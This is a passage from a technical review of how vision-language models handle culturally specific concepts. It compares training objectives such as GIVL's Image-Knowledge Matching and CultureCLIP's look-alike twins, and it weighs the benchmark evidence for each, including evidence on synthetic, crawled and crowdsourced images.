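| So400m | mSigLIP | 54.2 | 57.5 | 94.3 | 27.1 | 33.3 |

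At the Large size, SigLIP 2 is better on everything. At the So400m size, it is better at geo-localisation, about equal on household objects and 8.5 points worse on landmarks. SigLIP 2 also has new training objectives, so the comparison cannot show how much the 10% contributed. mSigLIP is behind SigLIP 2 on all five tests, so a larger share of other languages is not enough by itself.

Image resolution has a large effect on geo-localisation. When Tschannen and colleagues doubled the width and height of the images for the Large SigLIP 2, its accuracy in identifying where Dollar Street photos were taken rose from 26.8% to 32.5%, about as much as the largest model in the 100-billion study gained from ten times the data. Its accuracy in recognising the objects stayed at 55.2%. Higher resolution presumably makes clues such as signs and building details easier to read.

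Scores from different papers are not comparable, even when the test has the same name. Chuang and colleagues report that a So400m SigLIP 2 scores 36.7% on Dollar Street and 48.5% on landmarks, whereas Tschannen and colleagues report 55% to 57% and 66% to 69% for models of that size. The two teams must have set up the tests differently, so MetaCLIP 2's 20-point lead over SigLIP 2 on landmarks holds only for Meta's version of the test.

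MetaCLIP 2 also did better than SigLIP 2 in a later comparison. *Where Do Multilingual Vision-Language Encoders Fail on Low-Resource Languages?* (2026) reports results on CVQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about pictures from many cultures, asked in local languages. Across Spanish, Chinese, Korean, Bengali, Filipino and Hindi, MetaCLIP 2 averaged 64% and SigLIP 2 averaged 47%. In Filipino, MetaCLIP 2 scored 49.8% and SigLIP 2 scored 28.6%, where guessing among the four options would give 25%. These scores depend on understanding the question as well as the picture, so SigLIP 2's smaller share of non-English text may explain much of the difference.

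SigLIP 2 nevertheless has the wider influence on grounding because Gemma and Qwen models use its image encoders, according to *MultiInpaintCOCO* (2026). It also holds the top nine places in the encoder ranking in *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026). That ranking averages 11 general tests, such as reading documents and captioning COCO photographs, none of which measures geographic variety. Google DeepMind's newer encoder, *TIPSv2*, focuses on matching text more closely to individual image patches. That could help a model draw a box around a bayong, but only if it has learned the word's meaning from its training data.

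## The case for training objectives built around cultural knowledge

More data gives a model more pictures of bayongs, but contrastive training still uses each one by matching it with its caption. A caption like "market day in Cebu" does not explain what a bayong is or how it differs from other bags. A different training objective (the quantity that training minimises) might help a model learn more from each picture. Bhatia and colleagues attributed TCL's good retrieval score to an extra objective, though one unrelated to culture.

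Yin, Gao and colleagues (2023) made the main attempt to build cultural knowledge into the training objective itself with *GIVL*, short for "Geographically Inclusive Vision-and-Language Pre-trained model". They thought it unrealistic to collect labelled pictures from every region for fine-tuning, because most workers on Amazon's crowdsourcing platform, Mechanical Turk, were in the United States and India and might not know other cultures well. Instead, they used unlabelled pictures together with text that explains them.

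Two observations support building training objectives around cultural knowledge. First, concepts in the same category can differ greatly between cultures. Christmas and Chinese New Year are both festivals, but they have different rituals and decorations, so a model should connect the two and still tell them apart. Second, objects that look alike can belong to unrelated categories. A Chinese paper cutting can be red and round like a frisbee, and a stick of sugar cane can look like a flute.

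### Pictures with encyclopedia text

GIVL was trained on 3.17 million images. Of these, 2.95 million came from WIT, a dataset of Wikipedia images with their captions and surrounding article sections. These sections often describe customs or history that the image does not show. The rest came from COCO and two similar datasets, and Yin and colleagues paired each of these images with the first sentence of a Wikipedia article about an object in its caption. They used only the WIT images with English captions, about 30% of the dataset, so GIVL was not trained on concepts that appear only in the other 70%.

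An object detector finds regions in the picture and gives each one a vector and a tag, such as "poster". GIVL then processes the caption, the knowledge text, the tags and the region vectors in a single network with 112 million parameters. This lets GIVL relate individual words to individual regions, unlike CLIP, which compares only the final image and text vectors.

Building a training example requires knowing which concept a picture shows and which category that concept belongs to. A program extracts both by parsing sentences. From the caption "Chinese paper cuttings in a shop", it takes the main noun and its modifiers, "Chinese paper cuttings", as the concept. To find the category, it looks up the concept on Wikipedia and takes the same kind of phrase from the article's first sentence. For the torii, that phrase is "a traditional Japanese gate".

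The category therefore includes the culture, which could produce poor matches. The program compares two categories by averaging the word vectors in each and taking the cosine similarity of the averages. If the vectors of any two different words were at right angles, "traditional Japanese gate" would have a similarity of 0.67 with "traditional Japanese garment" but only 0.33 with "monumental stone gate". The program would then match a torii with a kimono before it matched it with a gate from another country, although the purpose was to connect things of the same kind across cultures. Real word vectors are not at right angles, so this may happen less often than the example suggests. Yin and colleagues acknowledge that the extracted categories are imperfect but give no error rate.

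### Image-Knowledge Matching

The first new objective, Image-Knowledge Matching, trains the model to classify the relationship between a picture and a knowledge text as one of three types. The table illustrates these with the paper's example of a picture of Chinese paper cuttings, but the text about sugar cane is invented.

| Relation between text and picture | Example of the text's subject | Share of training examples |
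|---|---|---|
| The text describes the concept in the picture | Chinese paper cuttings | 50% |
| The text describes a concept from an unrelated category | Sugar cane | 25% |
| The text describes a different concept from a similar category | Jewish paper cuttings | 25% |

For an unrelated text, the program picks a random concept whose category has a similarity below 0.3 to the category of the pictured concept. For a text from a similar category, it draws 200 concepts at random and keeps the one whose category is most similar. A sample of 200 will often contain nothing very close, so the model will get a looser match. If one concept in a thousand were a kind of paper art, only 18% of samples would include one.

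The loss is the average of

$$-\log p(y\mid c,k,t,v)$$

over the training examples, where $y$ is the correct relation, $c$ the caption, $k$ the knowledge text, $t$ the tags and $v$ the region vectors. A model that ignored its input and always answered with the shares in the table would have a loss of 1.04. Giving the correct relation a probability of 0.8 would reduce this to 0.22.

The formula includes the caption in the input, which creates a possible shortcut. If the caption mentions Chinese paper cuttings and the text describes Jewish ones, the model can work out the relation without using the picture. Yin and colleagues did not test a version without captions, so it is unclear how much this objective teaches the model about what things look like.

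### Image Edit Checking

The second new objective, Image Edit Checking, depends more on the picture. In half of the training examples, the program replaces one object's vector with the vector of a similar-looking object from another picture. The model has to decide whether the picture has been edited.

The program must first find the object that the caption names, which is difficult because the detector can assign only a limited set of labels. From the ten largest objects in the picture, the program chooses the one whose tag is closest in meaning to the concept's category. In the paper's example, the category is art and the detector has tagged a paper cutting as a poster. The program replaces that tag, and any other "poster" tag in the picture, with "Chinese paper cuttings".

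To find a look-alike, the program collects all the objects detected in 20 random pictures. It discards those from similar categories, again using the threshold of 0.3, and takes the object whose vector is closest to the original's, which in the example is a red frisbee. Twenty pictures will rarely contain such a good look-alike, so many of the swaps must be easier to detect.

GIVL keeps two standard objectives as well. Masked language modelling hides some words for the model to fill in. Image-text matching asks whether the caption and the tags both fit the picture and, if not, which of them is wrong. The total loss is the sum of all four:

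$$L=L_{\text{MLM}}+L_{\text{ITM}}+L_{\text{IKM}}+L_{\text{IEC}}$$

One training example can serve both new objectives. If it contains the text about Jewish paper cuttings and the frisbee's vector, the correct output for the text is "different concept from a similar category", and the correct output for the picture is "contains a swapped object".

Learning which region a concept occupies could plausibly help with grounding, but Yin and colleagues did not test GIVL on drawing boxes.

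### What each objective added

GIVL's design follows VinVL, an earlier model trained with only the two standard objectives. Yin and colleagues retrained VinVL on GIVL's data for the same 500,000 steps, so the two models differ only in their objectives. They also trained versions of GIVL leaving out one new objective at a time, and another version with a simpler form of Image-Knowledge Matching, in which the model predicts only whether the text matches the picture. The table shows accuracy in per cent, except in the last column, which shows recall at 1 for finding Wikipedia images from their captions.

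| New objectives | Dollar Street | MaRVL | GD-VCR | WIT retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (retrained VinVL) | 1.2 | 69.7 | 69.1 | 25.4 |
| Image-Knowledge Matching only | 13.0 | 68.6 | 69.9 | 28.1 |
| Image Edit Checking only | 21.4 | 72.1 | 69.6 | 26.2 |
| Both, with two-way matching | 20.4 | 70.3 | 69.6 | 30.0 |
| Both (GIVL) | 27.3 | 72.5 | 70.3 | 28.0 |

GIVL's largest gain over VinVL, 26 points on Dollar Street, probably overstates its advantage in cultural knowledge. The original VinVL scored 1.3% and the retrained one 1.2%, while guessing among the test's 127 classes would give 0.8%, so neither could do the task. One reason may be that the test combines each class name with a passage of knowledge about the class, and GIVL had learned to match this kind of text with pictures. It is also hard to see why learning to detect swapped objects should alone raise accuracy from 1.2% to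 21.4%, so the baseline's score probably reflects a poor fit with the test format more than a lack of cultural knowledge.

CLIP is a more useful comparison. *Incorporating Geo-Diverse Knowledge into Prompting for Increased Geographical Robustness in Object Recognition* (Buettner, Malakouti and colleagues, 2024) reports that three versions of CLIP scored between 45.7% and 55.5% on Dollar Street without any knowledge text. These figures are only roughly comparable because the paper used 95 classes and averaged accuracy over classes, but the difference is too large for that to explain. CLIP was also trained on more than 100 times as many image-text pairs.

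On Dollar Street, GIVL's accuracy is 31.7% on Western pictures and 26.2% on the others, a gap of 5.5 points. The retrained VinVL's gap is less than one point, but only because its accuracy is close to chance in both groups. A small regional gap is therefore a good sign only when accuracy is reasonably high.

The comparison is fairer on MaRVL, which uses statements about pictures from five language communities, because the baseline can do the task. GIVL scored 2.8 points higher than the retrained VinVL. Nearly all of that gain came from Image Edit Checking, while Image-Knowledge Matching on its own lowered the score by a point. Yin and colleagues also compared MaRVL with NLVR2, a test of the same form with mostly Western concepts, and found that the gap between scores on the two tests fell from 8.3 points to 6.6. Three larger models trained on 4 to 16 million images without the new objectives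 scored slightly higher than GIVL on MaRVL, at 73.0% to 73.5%, but had wider gaps of 8.9 to 11.4 points.

### The Western gap on GD-VCR

The paper's main evidence for a smaller regional gap comes from GD-VCR, a set of questions about film and television stills. The original VinVL scored 11.0 points higher on Western stills than on the others, while GIVL's gap was 6.1 points. Some of the Western scores in the table, which lists scores by region, are derived from the paper's other figures. Those figures imply that about 31% of the questions are about Western stills.

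| Model | Western stills | Other stills | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original VinVL | 77.8 | 66.8 | 11.0 |
| Retrained VinVL | 74.9 | 66.5 | 8.5 |
| Image-Knowledge Matching only | 76.5 | 66.9 | 9.6 |
| Image Edit Checking only | 77.6 | 66.0 | 11.6 |
| GIVL | 74.6 | 68.4 | 6.1 |

The accuracy gap between Western and non-Western stills narrowed from 11.0 to 6.1 points, but about two thirds of that change comes from lower accuracy on Western stills. The original VinVL also trained on different data and for four times as many steps, so the retrained version is the right baseline. Compared with that baseline, the gap is 2.3 points narrower, mostly because accuracy on non-Western stills is two points higher.

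A two-point difference is about 12 of the roughly 610 non-Western questions. If GIVL and the retrained VinVL gave different results on a fifth of those questions, a difference of 12 would be about one standard deviation and could easily be due to chance. Neither objective alone narrowed the gap, which is another reason for caution. The version with only Image Edit Checking had the largest gap, although its figures may contain an error, because the paper prints exactly the same two scores for the version with two-way matching.

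Training GIVL for a million steps raised its accuracy on non-Western stills to 70.4% and reduced the gap to 5.0 points. No baseline had the same amount of training, so these results cannot be attributed entirely to the objectives.

### A simpler objective for retrieval

The three-way question did worst on image retrieval. With two-way matching, the model found the right Wikipedia image for 30.0% of captions, compared with 28.0% for GIVL, which needed a million steps, twice as many, to match this. This makes some sense, because retrieval only requires a model to separate the right picture from the wrong ones, and learning that a wrong text comes from a similar category does not directly help with that. The three-way version was better by seven points on Dollar Street and two on MaRVL, where recognising kinds of things may matter more.

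The retrieval result is also weak evidence about regional differences, because Yin and colleagues report one score for the whole test and recall at 1 does not measure how varied the results are. The test images come from Wikipedia, like most of GIVL's training data. Even so, the original VinVL, trained mainly on other sources, scored 27.8%, almost the same as GIVL at 500,000 steps.

The new objectives did little harm to performance on other tasks. Compared with the retrained VinVL, GIVL scored slightly higher on two standard tests of visual reasoning and slightly lower on captioning COCO photographs.

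### Why the method did not spread

GIVL belongs to a generation of models that combined several objectives in one network. *Multilingual Vision-Language Models, A Survey* (2025) describes one such model with four objectives, including filling in masked words and masked regions. Contrastive models encode images and text separately, so they need much less computation to use. GIVL has to process a Dollar Street picture 127 times, once with each class. Ranking GlobalRG's 3,000 pictures for 20 queries in the same way would take 60,000 passes through the network, while CLIP needs one pass per picture and one per query, or 3,020 in total.

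The new objectives also do not fit a contrastive model such as CLIP. Image Edit Checking swaps the vectors of detected objects, which CLIP does not have. Contrastive training can use a text about Jewish paper cuttings as a wrong caption for a picture of Chinese ones, but its loss has no separate label for mismatches within the same category.

When Yin and colleagues replaced GIVL's object detector with CLIP's image encoder, they also had to drop Image Edit Checking. The resulting model scored 18.0% on Dollar Street, compared with GIVL's 27.3%, which they take as evidence for the value of object vectors and Image Edit Checking. But this comparison changes both at once. The version of GIVL that kept the detector but lacked Image Edit Checking scored only 13.0%, so CLIP's features were better by five points. They were also better on MaRVL and GD-VCR, and about equal on retrieval.

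### Knowledge in contrastive models

Buettner and colleagues later added geographical knowledge to a contrastive model's objective, though on a much smaller scale. They considered GIVL's pretraining too resource-intensive. They left both of CLIP's encoders unchanged and trained only the prompt, replacing the words "a photo of a" with four learned vectors. They trained on 16 images per class, all from European homes in the Dollar Street dataset.

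To keep the prompt from fitting only European objects, they asked GPT-3 what each kind of object looks like in each of 49 countries outside Europe. The answers include details such as thatched roofs and bamboo cutlery. CLIP's text encoder turns each description, together with the country's name, into a vector, and averaging over descriptions and countries gives one knowledge vector for each class. The training loss is

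$$L=L_{\text{ce}}+\lambda\left(1-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{c=1}^{N}\cos(w_c,k_c)\right)$$

where $L_{\text{ce}}$ is the usual classification loss, $N$ the number of classes, $w_c$ the text vector that the learned prompt produces for class $c$, and $k_c$ the knowledge vector. The second term grows as the two vectors move apart, and $\lambda$ sets its weight.

KgCoOp, an existing method, uses a similar term but keeps the prompt close to CLIP's ordinary one, without any geographical knowledge, so it makes a good control. The table shows percentage accuracy with the better of two image encoders.

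| Method | Europe | Africa | Asia | Americas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KgCoOp | 73.1 | 54.4 | 62.6 | 68.7 |
| With geographical knowledge | 73.6 | 57.2 | 63.8 | 70.3 |

The gap between Europe and Africa fell from 18.7 to 16.4 points, and accuracy rose in every region. This is cleaner evidence than GIVL's that including knowledge in the objective can help, since the control works well and the results are averaged over three runs. The benefit is still modest and limited to the text side. If the image encoder gives a Burundian stove and a water heater nearly the same vector, no prompt can separate them.

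Other work added more general knowledge. *K-LITE* (2022) added WordNet and Wiktionary entries to the text in pretraining and at test time, and outperformed the same kind of model without them while using half the pretraining data. *ArK* (2023) added a knowledge loss to CLIP's training loss and reported better retrieval on data that require knowledge of particular entities. Neither was designed to narrow differences between regions.

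*WikiCLIP* (Ning, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) is the recent system most similar to GIVL. It identifies the Wikipedia entry that a picture belongs to. For each entry, a small trainable network combines the entry's picture and text into one vector, and contrastive training moves this vector towards other pictures of the same thing. The image encoder and the language model that processes the text stay fixed.

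WikiCLIP also trains on look-alikes, but it swaps the text, while GIVL swaps the object. It groups entries with similar-looking pictures into a batch, then pairs an entry's picture with the text of another entry from the batch. The network has to use the details of the text to reject the mismatched pair. The table shows accuracy on InfoSeek, a set of pictures to match with 100,000 Wikipedia entries.

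| Version | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Entry's picture only | 44.8 |
| Picture and text | 59.7 |
| Picture and text, similar pictures in each batch | 59.7 |
| Picture and text, swapped texts | 58.9 |
| Picture and text, similar pictures and swapped texts | 61.2 |

Knowledge text added 15 points, while the training on look-alikes added 1.5 and helped only when both of its parts were used. Changing the image encoder had a larger effect than either. Accuracy fell from 61.2% to 41.6% when one of OpenAI's CLIP encoders replaced a much larger one. Ning and colleagues tested entities of all kinds, and their main results do not show whether the gains are larger for some regions than for others.

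SigLIP 2's extra objectives, such as captioning, were also general. No widely used contrastive model appears to have adopted Image-Knowledge Matching or Image Edit Checking.

### What multimodal language models know but do not recognise

GIVL's approach may still be needed even though multimodal language models already contain a great deal of cultural knowledge from text. *Evaluating Cultural Knowledge Editing in Vision-Language Models* (Nikandrou, Pantazopoulos and colleagues, 2026) found that models cannot use much of this knowledge when they start from a picture. The study covered 11 models and 1,090 concepts, such as the nadaswaram, a South Indian wind instrument. The table shows four of the tests. In the last two columns, the model answers factual questions about a concept, first with its name in the question and then with a picture in place of the name.

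| Model | Describes it from its name | Recognises it in a picture | Facts, from name | Facts, from picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL 4B | 56.2 | 34.6 | 32.4 | 23.9 |
| Qwen3-VL 32B | 77.4 | 36.3 | 47.1 | 28.1 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 54.2 | 31.9 | 31.1 | 21.2 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 82.8 | 43.1 | 52.2 | 33.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 90.5 | 44.6 | 67.7 | 40.2 |

In the first two tests, recognition is harder than description because it requires the name of one particular instrument. A short description can be correct in general terms, and the instrument's name may reveal part of the answer. The two columns on facts make a fairer comparison, and GPT-5.2, a model from December 2025, still loses 27.5 points there when a picture replaces the name. Larger models are much better at describing concepts but only slightly better at recognising them. An eightfold increase in Qwen3-VL's size added 21 points to description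 and less than two to recognition.

Nikandrou and colleagues go rather far in calling textual and visual knowledge "largely decoupled" because describing a concept correlates only weakly with recognising it. GPT-5.2 recognised concepts it could describe 41.0% of the time, against 18.8% for those it could not. Its correlation is low partly because it could describe nearly all the concepts, leaving few it could not describe for comparison.

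Teaching a model to name a concept does not ensure that it can answer questions about that concept from a picture. Nikandrou and colleagues fine-tuned the last layer of the smaller Qwen3-VL on one picture that it had got wrong. The model then named the concept correctly every time in that picture and 63% of the time in a different one, but it answered only 14% of factual questions about the concept from the picture. Seven other methods did little better or worse, and most answers were unchanged. Nikandrou and colleagues conclude that training lacks an objective for consistency between text and images.

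Image-Knowledge Matching would supply only part of this because it gives the model the knowledge text as input. The model has to judge whether the text fits a picture, but it never has to recall the text from the picture.

### Knowledge as questions and answers

Training a model to answer questions about pictures requires it to recall knowledge, and this training needs no new objective. In *Grounding Multilingual Multimodal LLMs With Cultural Knowledge*, Nyandwi, Song and colleagues (2025) selected people, places, dishes and other entities linked to 42 countries from Wikidata. They turned facts about these entities into 22 million questions and answers in 39 languages, each with a picture. A typical question asks where "this person" was born, so the model must first identify the person from the picture. They then fine-tuned an existing model, Pangea, on part of this collection and general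 training data to produce CulturalPangea.

CulturalPangea scored 80.3% on MaRVL, up from 78.7% for Pangea, and 59.1% on CVQA, up from 56.9%. The average gain over seven tests was 5.0 points, but it falls to 3.3 without one entity-naming test, where the score rose by 15.1. The largest gains by subject were in heritage, media and food. Accuracy hardly changed on festivals, the category Yin and colleagues used to introduce GIVL. Wikidata's coverage is also uneven, and Nyandwi and colleagues note that richer countries such as Japan still have more pictures and entities in the collection.

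The image encoder, again from CLIP, stayed frozen throughout. Fine-tuning could therefore teach the model to use CLIP's vectors better, but could not add visual distinctions that they lack.

Other recent projects also change the data and keep the usual objective. *CultureVLM* (2025) fine-tuned existing models on material from more than 100 countries, using the model developers' training scripts with few changes. *NormViz* (Yerukola, Harel-Canada and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-VL on pictures of social customs with written explanations. On pairs of pictures that differ only in the relevant behaviour, the smaller Qwen3-VL model judged 27.7% of pairs correctly, up from 14.9% before fine-tuning.

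It is not yet known whether such training closes the gap between knowing a concept and recognising it. Nikandrou and colleagues took many of their concepts from Nyandwi and colleagues' collection but did not include CulturalPangea among the 11 models they tested.

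## The case for fine-tuning on look-alike concepts and synthetic images

Contrastive training does little to teach a model the difference between a bayong and similar objects, because random batches seldom put a rare concept together with its look-alike. Suppose the look-alike occurs once in 10 million image-text pairs. In a batch of 32,768 pairs, CLIP's batch size, the chance that one of the other pairs contains it is

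$$1-\left(1-10^{-7}\right)^{32{,}767}\approx 0.0033$$

About one in 300 batches that contain the concept also contains its look-alike. If the concept is as rare as the look-alike, it appears about 1,000 times in 10 billion training pairs, but only about three times in the same batch as the look-alike. In the other batches, the model can pick the right caption with only a rough representation of the concept.

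The main example in *CultureCLIP* pairs Yuelao, the Chinese god of love and marriage, with Taishang Laojun, a Daoist patriarch. CLIP recognises both as elderly Chinese deities but often mixes them up. People tell them apart by Yuelao's red thread, which stands for love, and Taishang Laojun's alchemy furnace, which stands for immortality.

The argument is weaker for common look-alikes. If one caption in 10,000 mentions a handbag, a typical batch has about three such captions, so training already includes many chances to separate bayongs from handbags. Two rare concepts rarely appear in the same batch unless someone puts them together deliberately, which takes little compute during fine-tuning. GIVL's swapped objects served a similar purpose in pretraining.

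### How CultureCLIP gets its pairs

Good photographs of rare concepts are scarce, so the researchers generated images instead. They started with a grid of 229 countries and eight categories: food, clothing, animals and plants, art, architecture, daily life, symbols and festivals. They collected candidate concepts from Wikipedia, then used Qwen2.5-VL, a multimodal language model, to remove those that did not clearly fit a category and to generate more for each country and category.

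For each concept, Qwen2.5-VL then named a "twin" from the same category that looks similar but has a different cultural meaning. This may be the weakest step. The example in the model's instructions pairs the erhu, a two-stringed fiddle, with the guzheng, a large zither, but both are Chinese and they look very different. The later quality scores do not measure whether twins look alike, so many pairs may be easy to tell apart. *Same or Not?* (2025), a general dataset of 561,000 questions about whether two pictures show the same object, uses a safer method. CLIP shortlists pictures with similar vectors, and people choose the final pairs.

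Next, Qwen2.5-VL wrote captions of under 15 words that put each concept in varied settings and mentioned its distinguishing features. The captions had to be short because CLIP's text encoder accepts at most 77 tokens and relies mostly on the first 20. Stable Diffusion 3.5, an image generator, then turned the captions into pictures, producing about 3,000 an hour on one GPU.

Finally, Qwen2.5-VL scored the pictures from 1 to 5 for realism, cultural accuracy and how well they matched the concept. A filter rejected any picture that got a 1 on any of these or averaged below 3. Of 99,996 samples, 73,823 passed, and about a third of those were food.

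### Putting the twin into the loss

The loss builds on two earlier methods. The first, NegCLIP, adds a wrong caption for every picture to CLIP's comparison. If $x_i$ is the vector of picture $i$, $y_i$ that of its caption and $z_i$ that of its twin's caption, the part of the loss that matches pictures to captions becomes

$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{e^{t\,x_i\cdot y_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{t\,x_i\cdot y_j}+\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{t\,x_i\cdot z_j}}$$

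The second sum is new, and it keeps the caption for Taishang Laojun among the options for every picture of Yuelao. In an invented example, the scale $t$ is 100, and a picture of Yuelao has a similarity of 0.3 with its own caption and with the Taishang Laojun caption, and 0.1 with every other caption in a batch of 2,048. Without the Taishang Laojun caption, the right caption has a probability of almost 1 and the loss is below 0.00001, so the model learns almost nothing from the picture. Including it lowers the probability to 0.5 and raises the loss to 0.69.

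TripletCLIP, the second method, adds the same loss with the roles reversed, so that a picture of Taishang Laojun also has to match its own caption better than it matches Yuelao's caption. CultureCLIP applies both losses to the captions and again to the concept names alone. Its final version gives captions a weight of 0.3 and names a weight of 0.7.

The researchers fine-tuned a small CLIP with LoRA, a technique that leaves the original weights alone and trains small matrices added to them.

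### How much the look-alikes contributed

The cultural tests are multiple choice, including the two that reuse GlobalRG's pictures. For a grounding picture, the model picks which of four statements names the right object, instead of drawing a box. For a retrieval picture, it picks the right country. In CROPE, a third test, it chooses between the names of two concepts. The last two columns give the average recall at 5 for ordinary retrieval on COCO and Flickr30k, two sets of captioned photographs. Models with plus signs in their names, such as "CLIP++", are versions that the researchers fine-tuned on their own pictures and captions but without the bare names.

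| Model | GlobalRG, object | GlobalRG, country | CROPE | COCO | Flickr30k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 64.0 | 78.2 | 74.7 | 65.4 | 89.0 |
| CLIP++ (no twins) | 46.1 | 50.0 | 73.6 | 28.8 | 50.8 |
| NegCLIP++ | 66.3 | 78.4 | 79.3 | 65.5 | 89.2 |
| TripletCLIP++ | 64.8 | 78.5 | 79.3 | 65.5 | 89.3 |
| CultureCLIP | 69.5 | 78.6 | 78.8 | 66.3 | 89.3 |

The main gain from fine-tuning is 5.49 points over CLIP in naming GlobalRG's objects, with almost no gain in naming countries. General ability did not suffer. Accuracy on ImageNet stayed at 63.37%, and on seven other classification tests it changed by less than a quarter of a point.

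CLIP++ probably collapsed because it was trained without LoRA, even though the CultureCLIP paper describes every model in the table as trained with it. The paper takes the collapse as a sign that fine-tuning fails without look-alikes. But a run that used the full CultureCLIP loss without LoRA scored almost the same as CLIP++, with identical results on two of the cultural tests and a one-digit difference on the third. A separate set of experiments, all with LoRA, gives a fairer comparison.

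| Training | GlobalRG, object | GlobalRG, country | CROPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Captions, no twins | 67.0 | 77.4 | 79.2 |
| Captions, with twins | 66.3 | 77.5 | 79.3 |
| Captions and names, no twins | 67.3 | 77.3 | 79.3 |
| Captions and names, with twins, equal weights | 67.1 | 78.3 | 78.6 |
| Captions and names, with twins, final weights | 69.5 | 78.6 | 78.8 |

With captions alone or with equal weights, the twins made almost no difference. Most of the improvement over CLIP came simply from fine-tuning on the generated pictures. The final version leads the best version without twins by only 2.2 points in naming objects, or about 13 pictures if the test uses all 591 in GlobalRG. That lead could easily be luck. Small technical choices also matter about as much as the method. Doubling the rank of LoRA's matrices, which sets how much they can change the model, lowered the score for objects from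 69.5% to 65.3%.

With LoRA, the quality filter raised scores by at most about a point, though it also cut the training data by a quarter. CultureCLIP still missed some distinctions. Both it and CLIP mistook a painting in the precise *gongbi* style for one in the freehand *xieyi* style, CLIP with 78% confidence and CultureCLIP with 72%.

### Better evidence from a few real photographs

*LiteEmbed* (Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi, 2026) makes a much stronger case for look-alikes and needs only three to five real photographs per concept. It leaves both of CLIP's encoders unchanged and learns one new "word" for each concept, a vector that goes into the text encoder in place of the concept's name.

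One of their examples is anarsa, an Indian sweet that CLIP never identified correctly. When they trained a new word for anarsa only to match the photographs, accuracy rose to 100%. They then did the same for malapua, another round, golden-brown sweet, and accuracy on anarsa fell to 30%. Training had given both words the same visual features and moved them away from other sweets in CLIP's text space, towards savoury snacks such as kachori.

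To prevent this, Agarwal and colleagues have a language model list broader terms for the concept, such as "Indian sweet", and likely look-alikes. CLIP keeps only the look-alikes whose names match the photographs well. The researchers then apply principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most, to the text vectors of both lists. The directions with the most variation mainly separate broad categories, such as cats from cars, and those with less variation separate finer ones, such as two breeds of cat. The loss is

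$$L=L_{\text{align}}+\lambda_1L_{\text{coarse}}+\lambda_2L_{\text{fine}}$$

where the first term matches the word to the photographs, the second keeps it close to the broader terms along the broad directions, and the third pushes it away from the look-alikes along the fine ones.

On a test with 80 Indian foods, CLIP's accuracy was 39.1%. It rose to 45.3% with the first term, 52.6% with the first two and 69.1% with all three. The third term, which separates look-alikes, added the most, at 16.5 points.

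The new words also helped retrieve pictures of rare concepts and locate objects. They raised precision at 5 for retrieving the Indian foods from 26.2% to 68.7%. On a set of Japanese food pictures, they raised the mean IoU of a detector that uses CLIP's text encoder from 0.37 to 0.72. CultureCLIP's retrieval tests use only general photographs, and none of its tests involves locating an object.

The image encoder never changed in these experiments, so its vectors must already have contained much of what distinguishes anarsa from malapua. CLIP lacked a word that matched those vectors. This may not be true of every concept. The method also requires somebody to know which concepts are missing and supply photographs of each, and the model learns nothing about the rest. Still, the results suggest trying a few good photographs before generating 100,000 images.

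### What image generators get wrong

One objection to synthetic pictures is that image generators are trained on the same lopsided web data as CLIP. A generator trained on few pictures of bayongs may produce an ordinary basket, and fine-tuning on that picture then teaches the model that a bayong looks like that. *Where Culture Fades* (2025) reports that several generators often produce generic pictures without the features of the culture in the prompt.

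Three PhD-level experts rated a sample of the pictures that passed CultureCLIP's filter. The table compares their ratings with Qwen2.5-VL's on the 1-to-5 scale.

| Category | Realism, experts | Cultural accuracy, Qwen2.5-VL | Cultural accuracy, experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily life | 4.48 | 4.15 | 4.10 |
| Symbols | 4.47 | 3.98 | 3.83 |
| Animals and plants | 4.18 | 4.28 | 3.80 |
| Food | 4.52 | 3.75 | 3.55 |
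| Festivals | 4.17 | 3.99 | 3.53 |
| Clothing | 4.55 | 4.00 | 3.43 |
| Art | 4.43 | 4.09 | 2.92 |
| Architecture | 4.18 | 4.00 | 2.92 |

The experts found the pictures realistic in every category but rated art and architecture below 3 for cultural accuracy. Qwen2.5-VL, however, rated art third highest of the eight categories. The same model had described the concepts and written the captions, so if it was wrong about what something looks like, it would probably rate a picture with the same mistake highly. The experts' ratings are uncertain too, since three people cannot know the customs of 229 countries at first hand.

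Other automatic checks have similar problems. *Exposing Blindspots* (2025) reports a test in which generators edited pictures in five steps. People's ratings of quality fell by 44% on average, while CLIPScore, which uses CLIP to measure how well a picture matches its text, rose slightly.

### Crowdsourced, crawled and generated pictures

In *Crowdsource, Crawl, or Generate?*, Cahyawijaya, Lovenia and colleagues (2025) compared synthetic pictures with crowdsourced and crawled ones while building SEA-VL, a collection of pictures from South East Asia. They first asked people to submit their own photographs with captions in English and their native language, which produced about 10,000 pictures in 85 days. At least 89% were culturally relevant.

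They also searched existing web collections for pictures similar to known South East Asian ones, using the average cosine similarity between image vectors. They kept about one in 750 of the 1.28 billion pictures they started with, which left 1.27 million after they removed duplicates. The filtering took four days, and about 85% of the pictures they checked were relevant. This method probably works best for things that resemble the reference pictures, so it could easily miss a craft or ceremony that those pictures leave out.

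For the third method, image generation, Cahyawijaya and colleagues tested four generators with prompts such as "An image of people eating X", where X was a local dish. Raters scored how correct the pictures were from 1 to 3. Real photographs averaged close to 3. The best generator, Stable Diffusion 3.5, averaged 1.38 for traditions and 1.42 for food, so at most 21% of its food ratings can have been a 3. The researchers recommend crawling for training data, crowdsourcing for test data, and avoiding generated pictures wherever cultural accuracy matters.

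Stable Diffusion 3.5 is also the generator behind CultureCLIP. The comparison may be a little unfair to CultureCLIP, because its captions describe what a concept looks like, while the SEA-VL prompts give only its name. Generators have also improved a lot. In *Qwen-Image-Bench* (2026), professional raters gave OpenAI's GPT Image 1 an overall score of 5.25 out of 10 and its successor, GPT Image 2, a 9.10. Those scores cover qualities such as aesthetics and realism but not cultural accuracy. *Learning Cultural Vectors for Cross-Cultural Generation* (November 2026) warned that current systems may still show underrepresented cultures inaccurately or as stereotypes. Repeating the SEA-VL comparison with the newest generators would be an easy way to check how much of the problem remains.

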